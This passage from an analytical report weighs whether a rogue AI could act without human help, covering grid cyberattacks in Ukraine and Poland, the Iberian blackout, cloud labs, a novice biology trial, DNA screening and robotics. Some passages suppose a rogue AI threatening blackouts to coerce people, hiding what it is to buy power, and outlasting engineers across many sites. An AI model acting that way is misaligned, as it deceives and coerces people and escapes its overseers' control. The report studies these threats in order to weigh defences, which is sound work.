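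Larger sites can also be unstaffed. The substations that connect Polish wind and solar farms to the grid typically have no staff on site and are managed remotely, according to the January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. This part of the grid therefore passes the network test easily.

Organisations that run infrastructure are adopting generative AI and AI agents faster than methods of checking them are maturing, according to *SoK*, a review of the security research by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026). In the review's invented example, a transmission company uses an AI assistant to help sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise operators. During an emergency, a tired operator accepts the assistant's advice, which looks reasonable but is unsafe.

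In that example somebody has tampered with the information the assistant relies on. A rogue AI working as the assistant would not need such tampering, and it would not have to break in, because the company would have installed it. It would still need the operator's approval. Thapa and colleagues recommend keeping human approval for important actions, along with narrow permissions and a way to undo mistakes. These limits will help only if the operator has the time and knowledge to disagree with the advice.

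### Attacks on the Ukrainian grid

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* gives the account of a US government team that interviewed staff at six affected organisations. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state. People operated the controls remotely throughout the attack, so it needed human labour as well as software.

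The companies had power back within hours. At one of them, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by a security training organisation and the American electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats. Staff had to go to the substations and operate them by hand, as CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* explains. (CCDCOE is a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.)

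The American team concluded that the attackers did some of the damage to the companies' computers to interfere with restoration. The damage did not keep the power off for long, but the three companies were still working under constraints when the team reported two months later. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the attack cut off a very small share of the country's customers for a limited time. They thought the companies themselves would probably rate it as high or critical.

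A second attack came on the night of 17 December 2016 and blacked out northern Kyiv and some of the surrounding area. It was fully automated, according to CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, whereas in the attack a year earlier people had switched off the substations themselves. Engineers at Ukrenergo, the national grid company, changed to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes. They finished in about 75 minutes, its acting chief said in IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*. Ukrenergo suspected an attack immediately and later confirmed it, SecurityWeek reported.

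Automating the attack did not make the blackout longer. This is only weak evidence about what better software could do, because the 2016 attack affected a single substation, which is much easier to restore than several dozen. But both blackouts ended because Ukrainian crews could still operate the equipment without the computers, and the attackers could not stop them remotely.

### Long-term access in the United States

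In February 2024 US security agencies warned about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state. The group had entered the networks of American energy, communications, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt physical services in a crisis or conflict, but did not report that it had caused a power cut.

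The Volt Typhoon case shows that intruders can stay inside infrastructure companies for years if nobody notices them, which matters because a rogue AI might wait before acting. The case does not show that the group could have kept its access after the owners discovered the intrusion, or operated the equipment for any length of time. Much of the access the agencies described was to ordinary office networks, from which an attacker would still have to reach the operational technology that controls the equipment.

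### The attack on Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that produces heat and electricity. CERT Polska compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy. It found that the computers used in the attacks overlapped strongly with those of a group that security companies call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly.

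The farms lost contact with the companies that run the local distribution networks but kept generating electricity. According to a US government alert quoted by CyberScoop, the network operator could no longer monitor or control them as intended. CERT Polska thought the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. It said Poland's power system would have remained stable at that time even if all 30 farms had stopped.

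The heat and power plant supplied heat to almost half a million customers. The attackers had been inside its network long enough to steal sensitive information about how the plant worked. But when they tried to start their destructive program, the plant's security software blocked it, and nobody lost heating.

More than seven months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another victim, a smaller heat and power plant that serves 50,000 residents. The attack had shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system there. The operators restarted both quickly, and again no customer lost heat. Investigators took more than three months to work out how the attackers had done it.

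In January, public evidence indicated that the attackers had damaged a lot of control equipment without stopping any power generation. By August, the follow-up had made clear that they had also stopped a turbine. Other governments and companies may be keeping similar incidents secret, so the lack of public reports of a worse attack is not strong evidence that none has happened.

People carried out all these operations. An AI model has beaten AISI's simulated industrial control system, "Cooling Tower", but that test had no live turbine and no operators ready to restart one. The public evidence therefore places AI attacks on grids at the trial stage, while people have already caused real blackouts.

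### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

The largest recent grid failure in Europe was an accident. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, and a small part of France lost it briefly. About 60 million people were affected, according to FAU (2025), a German university. Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025) reported that a Spanish government committee had ruled out a cyberattack.

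The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, found no single cause for the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The voltage, which is roughly the electrical equivalent of pressure in a water pipe, rose too high. Generators disconnect themselves when this happens to avoid damage. Some of the Spanish generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so when they disconnected, it rose further and more generators disconnected.

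Three groups of generators, with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts, disconnected within 20 seconds. Their output was only about 8% of Spain's total load at the time, which Digital Substation gives as 25,638 megawatts. The lines connecting Spain to France and Morocco disconnected within four seconds of the last group.

The automatic defences cut off customers, as designed. That is the right response to a shortage of power, but it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Spain had other equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to switch it on manually. Only about 58% of its capacity was connected when the crisis began, and there was no time to connect the rest.

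Manual operation is not always an advantage. It let the Ukrainians work around computers they could not trust, but in Spain it was too slow to prevent the collapse. ENTSO-E recommends modernising the defences to deal with rapid voltage changes. That is sensible, but it probably means more automation, and the new equipment will need protection from intruders.

Restarting a grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with a few that can start without it, which is called a black start. They use each one to power a small area around it, then gradually join these islands together while keeping supply and demand in balance. Spain had eight of them running by 15:30, about three hours after the collapse, according to Power Peak Digest. Hydroelectric plants and the connections to France and Morocco supplied much of the early power, as ACER's *Expert panel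 to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) describes. (ACER is the EU's agency for energy regulators.)

Some of the first attempts at a black start failed, and several lines disconnected again after engineers reconnected them. Portugal's transmission system was back at 00:22. Spain's grid company had power in all its substations by 04:00 and was meeting 99.95% of demand by 07:00 (Red Eléctrica, 2025). The recovery took less than 19 hours. Most of Europe's grid did not need restarting, because it had separated from Spain automatically and safely (heise online, *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*).

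The blackout shows that a modern grid can fail completely in less than two minutes and that people can restart one within a day. But the recovery is an optimistic guide to what would happen after an attack, because Spain's equipment was largely undamaged, its neighbours had power to spare, and nobody was trying to stop the engineers. The engineers could also trust their instrument readings.

### Why holding a grid down is harder

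In the publicly known cyberattacks on grids, the worst result was a blackout of several hours. Many of the Polish sites kept generating electricity even though the attackers had got into their control equipment. Attackers can therefore disrupt a grid, but not reliably, and engineers have restored power quickly each time.

Longer blackouts are possible in principle. GAO considers the US grid generally resilient, but says that replacing equipment after damage to many substations could take months or years. It also thinks recovery may be harder after a cyberattack than after a hurricane. Hurricanes can be forecast, which gives utilities time to prepare crews, and the damage is mostly in one region. A cyberattack may come without warning and affect sites far apart, so crews would be spread thinly.

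Nobody has a good estimate of how much damage a cyberattack on the grid could do. Federal assessments have suggested that an attack could cause widespread power cuts in the United States. But the Government Accountability Office found that one Department of Energy assessment modeled only part of the grid, as it was around 1980. That grid had almost no solar power and far fewer networked controls, so the assessment could have overstated or understated the danger.

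An AI might be more persistent than human attackers. People get tired, and few know how to attack industrial equipment, but copies of a capable AI could work on hundreds of sites at once and try again whenever engineers restored one. Engineers could respond by disconnecting the remote controls and working by hand, as the Ukrainians did. That would be slow and require many people, but it would put the equipment out of the AI's reach unless the AI had already damaged it. This would work less well on a grid that got much of its power from small household inverters, since no utility has enough staff to visit 200,000 houses.

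The evidence does not rule out an AI that could keep a grid shut down, but it includes no example of anyone doing so over a computer network. A rogue AI would also have a reason to avoid causing a blackout, because it would need electricity for its own computers. Backup generators could keep some data centres running for a time, but they need fuel.

### Running a grid against its staff

Running a grid would be much harder than disrupting it, because an attacker who wants to use the electricity has to keep everything working. In the Polish attack, the attackers destroyed the equipment that connected the farms to their network operator. This prevented the operator from controlling the farms remotely, but it also made it harder for the attackers to do so.

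A rogue AI that took over a control room's computers and left them intact might be able to forecast demand and choose which power stations to use, since software does this kind of work well. But it would also need power station staff to follow its instructions, suppliers to deliver fuel, and crews to repair lines after storms. Any of them could refuse once they realised who was giving the orders. An engineer at a substation could also open a circuit breaker by hand. There is no public case of an intruder running a grid this way for even a day.

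The obstacle may matter less than this suggests, because a rogue AI could buy electricity without controlling the grid. The grid's staff would go on serving it as long as they did not know what it was or saw no reason to stop. It could also threaten a blackout to make people cooperate, and the threat would be fairly believable given the cyberattacks that cut power in Ukraine. But the utility would then know it had an intruder, and its engineers could look for the AI and switch to manual control.

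An AI would need to run a grid without its staff only after people had stopped cooperating. Public evidence suggests that the need for staff has weakened little as an obstacle since 2016. The controls are easier to reach over a network, but the grid still depends on the same sorts of workers.

### New protections

Regulators have responded to the greater exposure with compulsory security standards. GAO found that by 2019 the US energy regulator had approved 11 of them for the main power system, and 10 were in force. However, the power stations subject to the full set had at most about 20% of the country's generating capacity. Lighter rules applied to the rest, whose control systems each handled less than 1,500 megawatts.

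The organisation that enforces the standards had encouraged companies to divide large control systems into smaller ones, so that an intruder who got into one could affect less of the supply. It said many of the smaller systems had no remote connection. GAO still wanted the regulator to check whether the threshold was set at the right level, and the regulator agreed to do so. State governments generally oversee the local distribution networks, and their security rules vary.

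Separate networks are another protection. After the 2015 attack, CISA advised companies to isolate their control systems from untrusted networks, especially the internet, and to plan how to operate or shut down safely if the control system itself was being used against them. The advice was written with human hackers in mind, but a company could use the same plan against a rogue AI. According to CERT Polska, local grid companies in Poland typically require wind and solar farms to connect to them in a way that makes it harder for an intruder to move between the farm's systems and the company's.

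Some governments have also restricted foreign access to inverters and other equipment. Lithuania passed a law in 2024 to stop companies from China and other countries it considers hostile from remotely controlling its larger solar, wind and battery sites. Such laws address the danger that a foreign government could order a manufacturer to switch its products off. They offer less protection against a rogue AI, which could come from a friendly country and gain access through a trusted supplier. A rule that limited remote control by any company, foreign or domestic, would address both dangers, but owners would have to pay for more visits by engineers.

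Practicing recovery helps whatever the cause of the blackout. American utilities and government agencies rehearse their response to simulated attacks every other year in an exercise called GridEx. ENTSO-E wants European operators to pay more attention to testing black starts and to communication during a restoration, and the failed attempts in Spain suggest that this is needed. A generator meant to start without outside power may go unused for years, and so may the staff's knowledge of how to run a substation by hand. Utilities save money by sending fewer people to substations, and they could lose the skill that ended both Ukrainian blackouts unless they keep training the remaining crews.

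## Laboratories that can be run from a distance

Laboratory work, like operating a substation by hand, takes practical skill. Most of the debate about AI and laboratories concerns biology, because RAND's team could not rule out disease as a threat.

### Why laboratory work was a barrier

Biology experiments require hands to measure out liquids and move samples, and equipment that few people own. They also require tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. A beginner can read in a protocol, the written procedure for an experiment, that cells must be kept healthy and free of contamination. Experienced biologists would find it much harder to describe in writing how they recognize by eye that cells are starting to die.

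The Washington security think tank CNAS (2024) described this expertise as a historical barrier to dangerous uses of biology. It warned that laboratories that run experiments for customers could let people buy some of it instead of learning it themselves.

Even when AI is good at design, the barrier that applied to Lee's rocket remains. Somebody has to make and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it has any practical value, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI said that about 11% of the new proteins designed with its general-purpose GPT-6 models had attached to their targets in laboratory tests. Nobody could have been sure which ones would attach without testing them.

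### How a cloud lab works

*Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button* (Arias and Taylor) defines a cloud lab as an automated laboratory that lets researchers program and carry out physical experiments remotely. Customers can do this from a web browser while the machines work day and night, according to *What are Cloud Labs?* (Ireland, 2022).

The US company Ginkgo Bioworks runs a laboratory in Boston that can be operated from a distance. A customer's design goes to Ginkgo's control software, Catalyst, which uses a prewritten protocol to turn the design into instructions for each machine. The machines sit on carts, each carrying one kind of instrument, such as a liquid dispenser, a centrifuge or an incubator. Samples sit in plastic plates with hundreds of tiny wells. A robotic arm on each cart lifts a plate into the instrument and out again, and a track carries the plate to the next cart.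 After the last measurement, the software sends the data back to the customer.

The Guardian described a similar system of magnetic conveyor belts and robot arms at Strateos, another cloud lab company. The arms handle plates of a standard shape in a known position, which is far easier than the jobs general-purpose robots face.

The 2026 forum post *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* says that scientists and start-ups can buy time at only a handful of these laboratories, chiefly Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo. It was written in reply to a podcast guest who had recently put the number at "dozens, maybe a hundred". A RAND survey had identified 15 cloud lab organisations worldwide, but the post suggests that most of them are private companies' internal facilities. Strateos has also been shifting from hosting experiments to installing its software at clients' sites.

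Getting started takes time and money. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and each provider has its own software for describing experiments. The provider's staff help customers adapt their procedures to the machines, which can take several attempts. According to the post, the effort and expense are worthwhile mainly for people who want to test many samples or repeat one procedure many times.

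### GPT-5's protein experiments

Coscientist, a system that Boiko and colleagues described in Nature in 2023, was an early case of a language model directing laboratory equipment. It planned and ran chemical experiments. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a much larger project, for which OpenAI supplied the model, GPT-5, and Ginkgo supplied the laboratory.

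The aim was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This routine reaction produces proteins using an extract from broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. Scientists add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, energy sources and the protein's building blocks. The ingredients affect one another, so the cheapest mixture is hard to predict. The test protein glows green, so a machine could measure how much of it each mixture had made.

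GPT-5 designed the experiments one plate at a time, with up to 78 mixtures per plate and four copies of each. A program rejected any design that called for ingredients the laboratory did not have or volumes it could not dispense. Ginkgo's robots then combined the ingredients, left them to react, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on what might explain them and designed the next batch. The teams completed six rounds in six months.

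By the end, the ingredients for a gram of protein cost $422, 40% less than the $698 for the best mixture previously published. The new mixture also made 27% more protein per litre. These costs don't include staff or the use of the robots.

The $422 figure comes from small tubes that staff prepared by hand at the end, to match the kind used for the earlier record. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen probably reaches the liquid, the same mixture made only about a tenth as much protein. Another of GPT-5's mixtures, better suited to automation, cost $430 a gram in the tubes and made nearly three times as much protein in the plates as the previous record holder's estimated yield there.

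It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. For the first three rounds, the model had no internet access and relied on its training and its own earlier results. Before the fourth, the teams gave it a web browser, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Ginkgo's staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract. Results jumped in that round, but it is unclear how much each change contributed. Other groups had already used machine learning on this kind of reaction, but Smith and colleagues did not test GPT-5 against any of their programs.

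For the six rounds, the paper reports 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 on 580. The paper's closing discussion also uses the larger figures, and neither document explains the difference. Both pairs of figures give about 62 mixtures per plate, so the larger count probably includes about 100 similar plates from outside the six rounds.

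Only two of the 480 plates that reached the robots had a fundamentally flawed design. On one, GPT-5 had tried to get around a fixed volume to fit in more ingredients. On the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells. But this error rate covers only designs that had already passed the checking program. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as were needed because some would fail.

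### What people still did

Smith and colleagues call the laboratory autonomous and say that human intervention was "primarily limited" to preparing, loading and unloading materials. Their own account of who did what is longer. Ginkgo's staff:

- prepared the ingredients, loaded them onto the carts and took them off again, which occupied eight people at various times;
- made the cell extract, which took another eight, and designed the DNA, which an outside company then produced in bulk;
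- tested by hand which stock solutions the robots could dispense accurately, then diluted or replaced some of them;
- improved the DNA and the extract halfway through;
- decided which of the extra ingredients GPT-5 suggested they would buy;
- wrote every protocol that the robots followed.

Six more people helped monitor the laboratory remotely. Of the paper's 52 authors, 46 came from Ginkgo. Many will have worked on the project only part of the time, and some of this work would serve other customers too, but that is still a lot of people for one routine reaction.

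The stock solutions are an example of how the work was divided between GPT-5 and people. In the first round, supposedly identical wells gave very different results. GPT-5 detected this problem in the data and criticised it in its notes, but people had to find out which liquids were clogging or dispensing badly. After they changed the solutions, the typical variation within a plate fell from more than 40% on some early plates to 17%.

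In its summary, OpenAI lists human oversight among the study's limitations and says that laboratory work still involves practical details that need "experienced operators". Tacit knowledge was therefore as necessary as before, but Ginkgo's employees had it. A customer of such a laboratory could benefit from their skill without learning it or meeting them.

About a decade ago, a rogue AI would have needed a skilled person to follow its instructions at a bench. Now some laboratory equipment can be operated over a network, and in one trial an AI designed thousands of experiments for it. The trial was fairly realistic, since it took place in a commercial laboratory and dealt with a useful problem. But both companies wanted it to work, and the staff fixed problems as they arose. A rogue AI could not count on such cooperation.

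The choice of reaction also made success more likely. GPT-5 had to vary the amounts in one standard procedure thousands of times, and a machine could score each attempt by its brightness. The forum post argues that automation is best at this kind of work and much less useful for an unusual procedure that needs to be run only a few times. One of GPT-5's mixtures did not work reliably even for other proteins made in the same way. When the team tried it on twelve, a standard test clearly showed only six, though a more sensitive test detected nine.

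Smith and colleagues expect autonomous laboratories to increasingly replace traditional laboratory work within a few years. Their employers sell the model and the robots, which gives them an interest in predicting this, but the forecast is plausible for repetitive experiments. Cheaper automation is also spreading. The forum post mentions liquid-handling robots that cost about $16,000 and can be controlled by an AI coding tool. Their owners still need to understand the biology and deal with hardware faults.

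### The trial with 153 novices

An AI without access to a cloud lab could instead instruct a person. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helped people with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use AI, including the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off.

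The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The first of their five tasks was to measure small amounts of liquid accurately. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they received training only in safety and the use of AI. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

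The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show whether AI helped or hindered, but the low rates show that the work was hard for beginners in both groups. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

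The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made people less likely to succeed.

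Other measures were more favourable to AI. At keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. AI seems to have helped people start and make more progress, but it seldom helped them finish.

The cell-growing result also complicates the usual account of tacit knowledge. Specialists had expected this task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI taught themselves to do it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a movement after seeing someone do it.

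Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for AI's modest effect. Beginners may not notice when a model is wrong, and on one task the models often recommended the wrong materials. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

Scale Labs, however, reported on a study in which non-experts with AI beat trained experts on several biology tests done entirely on computers. The two results are compatible, because a computer test can measure whether somebody knows what to do but not whether they can do it with their hands.

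The trial is weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, because participants did most of their work with models from the first half of 2025. GPT-5, the model in the Ginkgo study, became available to them on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available four days before the end. Newer models are much stronger, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would have made success harder. It did not test what happens when an AI pays somebody who already has the skill.

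### Checks on orders and customers

Most experiments with a new biological design need physical DNA, which laboratories often order from specialist suppliers. Suppliers can therefore act as a checkpoint between a computer design and an experiment. To screen an order, a supplier compares it with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the DNA.

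The US government first issued guidance on screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that follow its screening rules, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness office. An executive order in May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace those rules, which left their future uncertain. In June 2026 a group of scientists, technologists and former officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

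The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the policy's main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The same rule applies to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory and must refuse jobs that the screening software has not authorised.

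The new policy has stronger enforcement than the old one. NIST will test suppliers, whereas the 2024 rules relied largely on suppliers' own statements. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was responsible. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Its main limit is that it works through federal money, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, though suppliers may choose to screen everyone. A later administration could change it, and NIST can do its part only if it has the budget. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to extend screening to the whole market, and both chambers have bills that would do so. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States has no single law on biosecurity with enforceable penalties,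 apart from a programme that covers listed agents and toxins.

Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on this problem, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), which argues that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio sets a target for more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

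Policymakers designed these checks for human customers, but customer screening may be the more useful part against a rogue AI. Software has no legal identity or workplace of its own, so a rogue AI would need a real person or organisation to place the order. The November policy puts the duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers, so it would still apply if a developer lost control of its model.

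Cloud labs raise some problems that DNA screening does not solve. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish arms control institute, says the labs pose challenges for export controls. Governments wrote many of those rules for equipment and know-how that cross a border, but a foreign customer can use a cloud lab's equipment without importing it. The forum post recommends that cloud labs screen requested procedures as well as DNA, and verify customers' identities. CNAS found in 2024 that most cloud labs already screened orders for malicious activity.

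The slow sign-up process provides some protection for now. Tessa Alexanian, a biosecurity specialist quoted in the post, describes starting with a cloud lab as more "establish a client relationship" than "open an account and make an order". The provider's scientists ask what an experiment is for because they have to help make it work. Providers have a commercial reason to shorten those conversations, and as they do, they will need another way to find out who wants the experiment and why.

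## Robots that can do physical work

Most physical work is far less predictable than moving plates around a cloud lab. A repair crew finds different damage at every fallen power line, and a delivery driver has to get around whatever is on the pavement. A rogue AI without human helpers would need robots that could do such work. In 2015 the best robots did it badly, even with trained people controlling them.

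### The robots of 2015

In June 2015 DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots that might help after a disaster such as the 2011 Fukushima meltdown. Each robot had one hour to complete eight tasks: drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, get past some rubble, climb a short flight of stairs, and do a surprise task.

Twenty-three teams competed in the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals. Their robots had to carry their own power, and DARPA deliberately gave the operators a poor connection for much of the contest. Ten teams scored more than half of the available points, up from three at the easier 2013 trials, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. The winner, Team KAIST of South Korea, finished in 44 minutes and 28 seconds and received $2 million (Crowe 2015, *7 Things We Learned After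 the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*).

Videos of robots falling over at the DARPA Robotics Challenge became very popular, but they did not show how much of the work people were doing remotely. Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge* called this human involvement a lesser-known fact about the event. Teams divided the work between operator and robot in different ways, and The Robot Report found that some divisions worked much better than others.

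*What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own accounts of their errors. Operators on all of the top six teams made serious errors that led to falls, resets, long delays or failed tasks. Most of the humanoids (robots shaped roughly like people) fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Small differences from the practice course also caused trouble. KAIST had problems because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and another team's robot fell after a four-centimetre error in judging the height of the ground. Atkeson's team used an Atlas, built by Boston Dynamics, which ran for hours or at most days between hardware failures.

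Many of the robots needed people to rescue them. Atkeson and colleagues thought only two of the teams that attempted every task would have been useful at a site where nobody could rescue the robots. They did not think any of the robots could have coped with the real Fukushima. A rogue AI in 2016 would therefore have found few useful robots to command, and it would have needed a repair crew and the skills of a trained operating team.

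### How robots learn now

In 2015 engineers wrote most of a robot's behaviour by hand. Many developers now use a vision-language-action model instead. The model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces a short burst of movement. It then repeats the process with new images that show the result. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large amounts of text and pictures, so it can recognise a cup before it has controlled an arm.

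The model then has to learn how to move. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance while a computer records the images and movements. After hundreds of demonstrations of a task, the developers train the model to reproduce the person's movements, according to an interview in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

Developers used to train a separate model for each task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes a Toyota Research Institute comparison of a model trained broadly before specialising with models each trained on a single task. Across 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task. Broad training also reduces the number of new demonstrations a task needs. The company Physical Intelligence reported using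 less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of a set of household challenges, though its robots succeeded only about half the time.

Control programs can practice in simulation without damaging real robots. *Simulation and Human Mocap* reports that HOVER, a program from a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA and its collaborators, learned to control a humanoid's body in simulation and then worked on real robots without further training. HOVER takes simple commands, such as a position for the hands or a walking speed, and converts them into rapid motor signals, so another model can choose what the robot does without having to keep it upright.

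General-purpose language models can also control robots by writing and running code. In September 2026 an OpenAI employee connected the company's GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, called the fifth version "astonishingly good". In Anthropic's tests of earlier models, the models mostly failed when they had to move each joint themselves, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already perform the movements.

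The hardware has also become cheaper. BloombergNEF, which surveys battery prices, put the average lithium-ion pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $400 in 2015, adjusted for inflation. Rivière and Denain list the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, at $13,500, and a humanoid from the American company Figure at $130,000. Endurance has improved less, and the best four-legged robots still run for only about two hours on a charge.

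### What robots managed in tests in 2026

Google DeepMind announced its newest vision-language-action model on 10 November 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026). The company had tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from a bulk container in the order the line needed them and placed them in sorted containers. A second model tracked the overall job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

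That is an impressive result for a real factory, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. According to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or whether it kept up with the line. In 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the model had needed only a few weeks of extra training and that its performance dropped very little on the real line, but his company sells the robot. The job also suited the robot, because the parts were familiar and somebody had arranged the containers.

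Success varied much more across DeepMind's other tasks. The new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, which the earlier one had never managed, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reported that the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. A person who can unscrew a bulb can nearly always screw one in, but a robot's success at one task is a poor guide to its success at a similar one.

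Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose models on a simulated Unitree G1. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

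Scores differed sharply between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to its goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and no model ended with any laundry in the washing machine. A simulation also leaves out worn motors and loose cables.

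Scores were lower on real robots. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot in 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks, and it succeeded 41.2% of the time. GPT-6 Astra had managed 19.6% two months earlier. The newer model could tie a knot. It could also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a firm that evaluates robot software, combines many such tests in an index. It found that language models now rank first and second, above every model designed specifically for robots. On the five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system could do 43% of the tasks in at least four out of five attempts in November 2026, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that.

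These systems are still slow and expensive. In one test on real robots, the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks, and it needed about 30 minutes and $115 in model use per success. Playground calculates that the best model would complete about nine in ten within a year if progress continued at the pace since September, but about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. The faster pace is based on only three months, and much of the recent jump came from two models released within eight days. Playground suggests that developers have begun training their models specifically for robots, since the gains are larger than the models' improvement at coding would predict. If so, more easy gains may follow, or developers may already have made most of them.

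### How small errors add up

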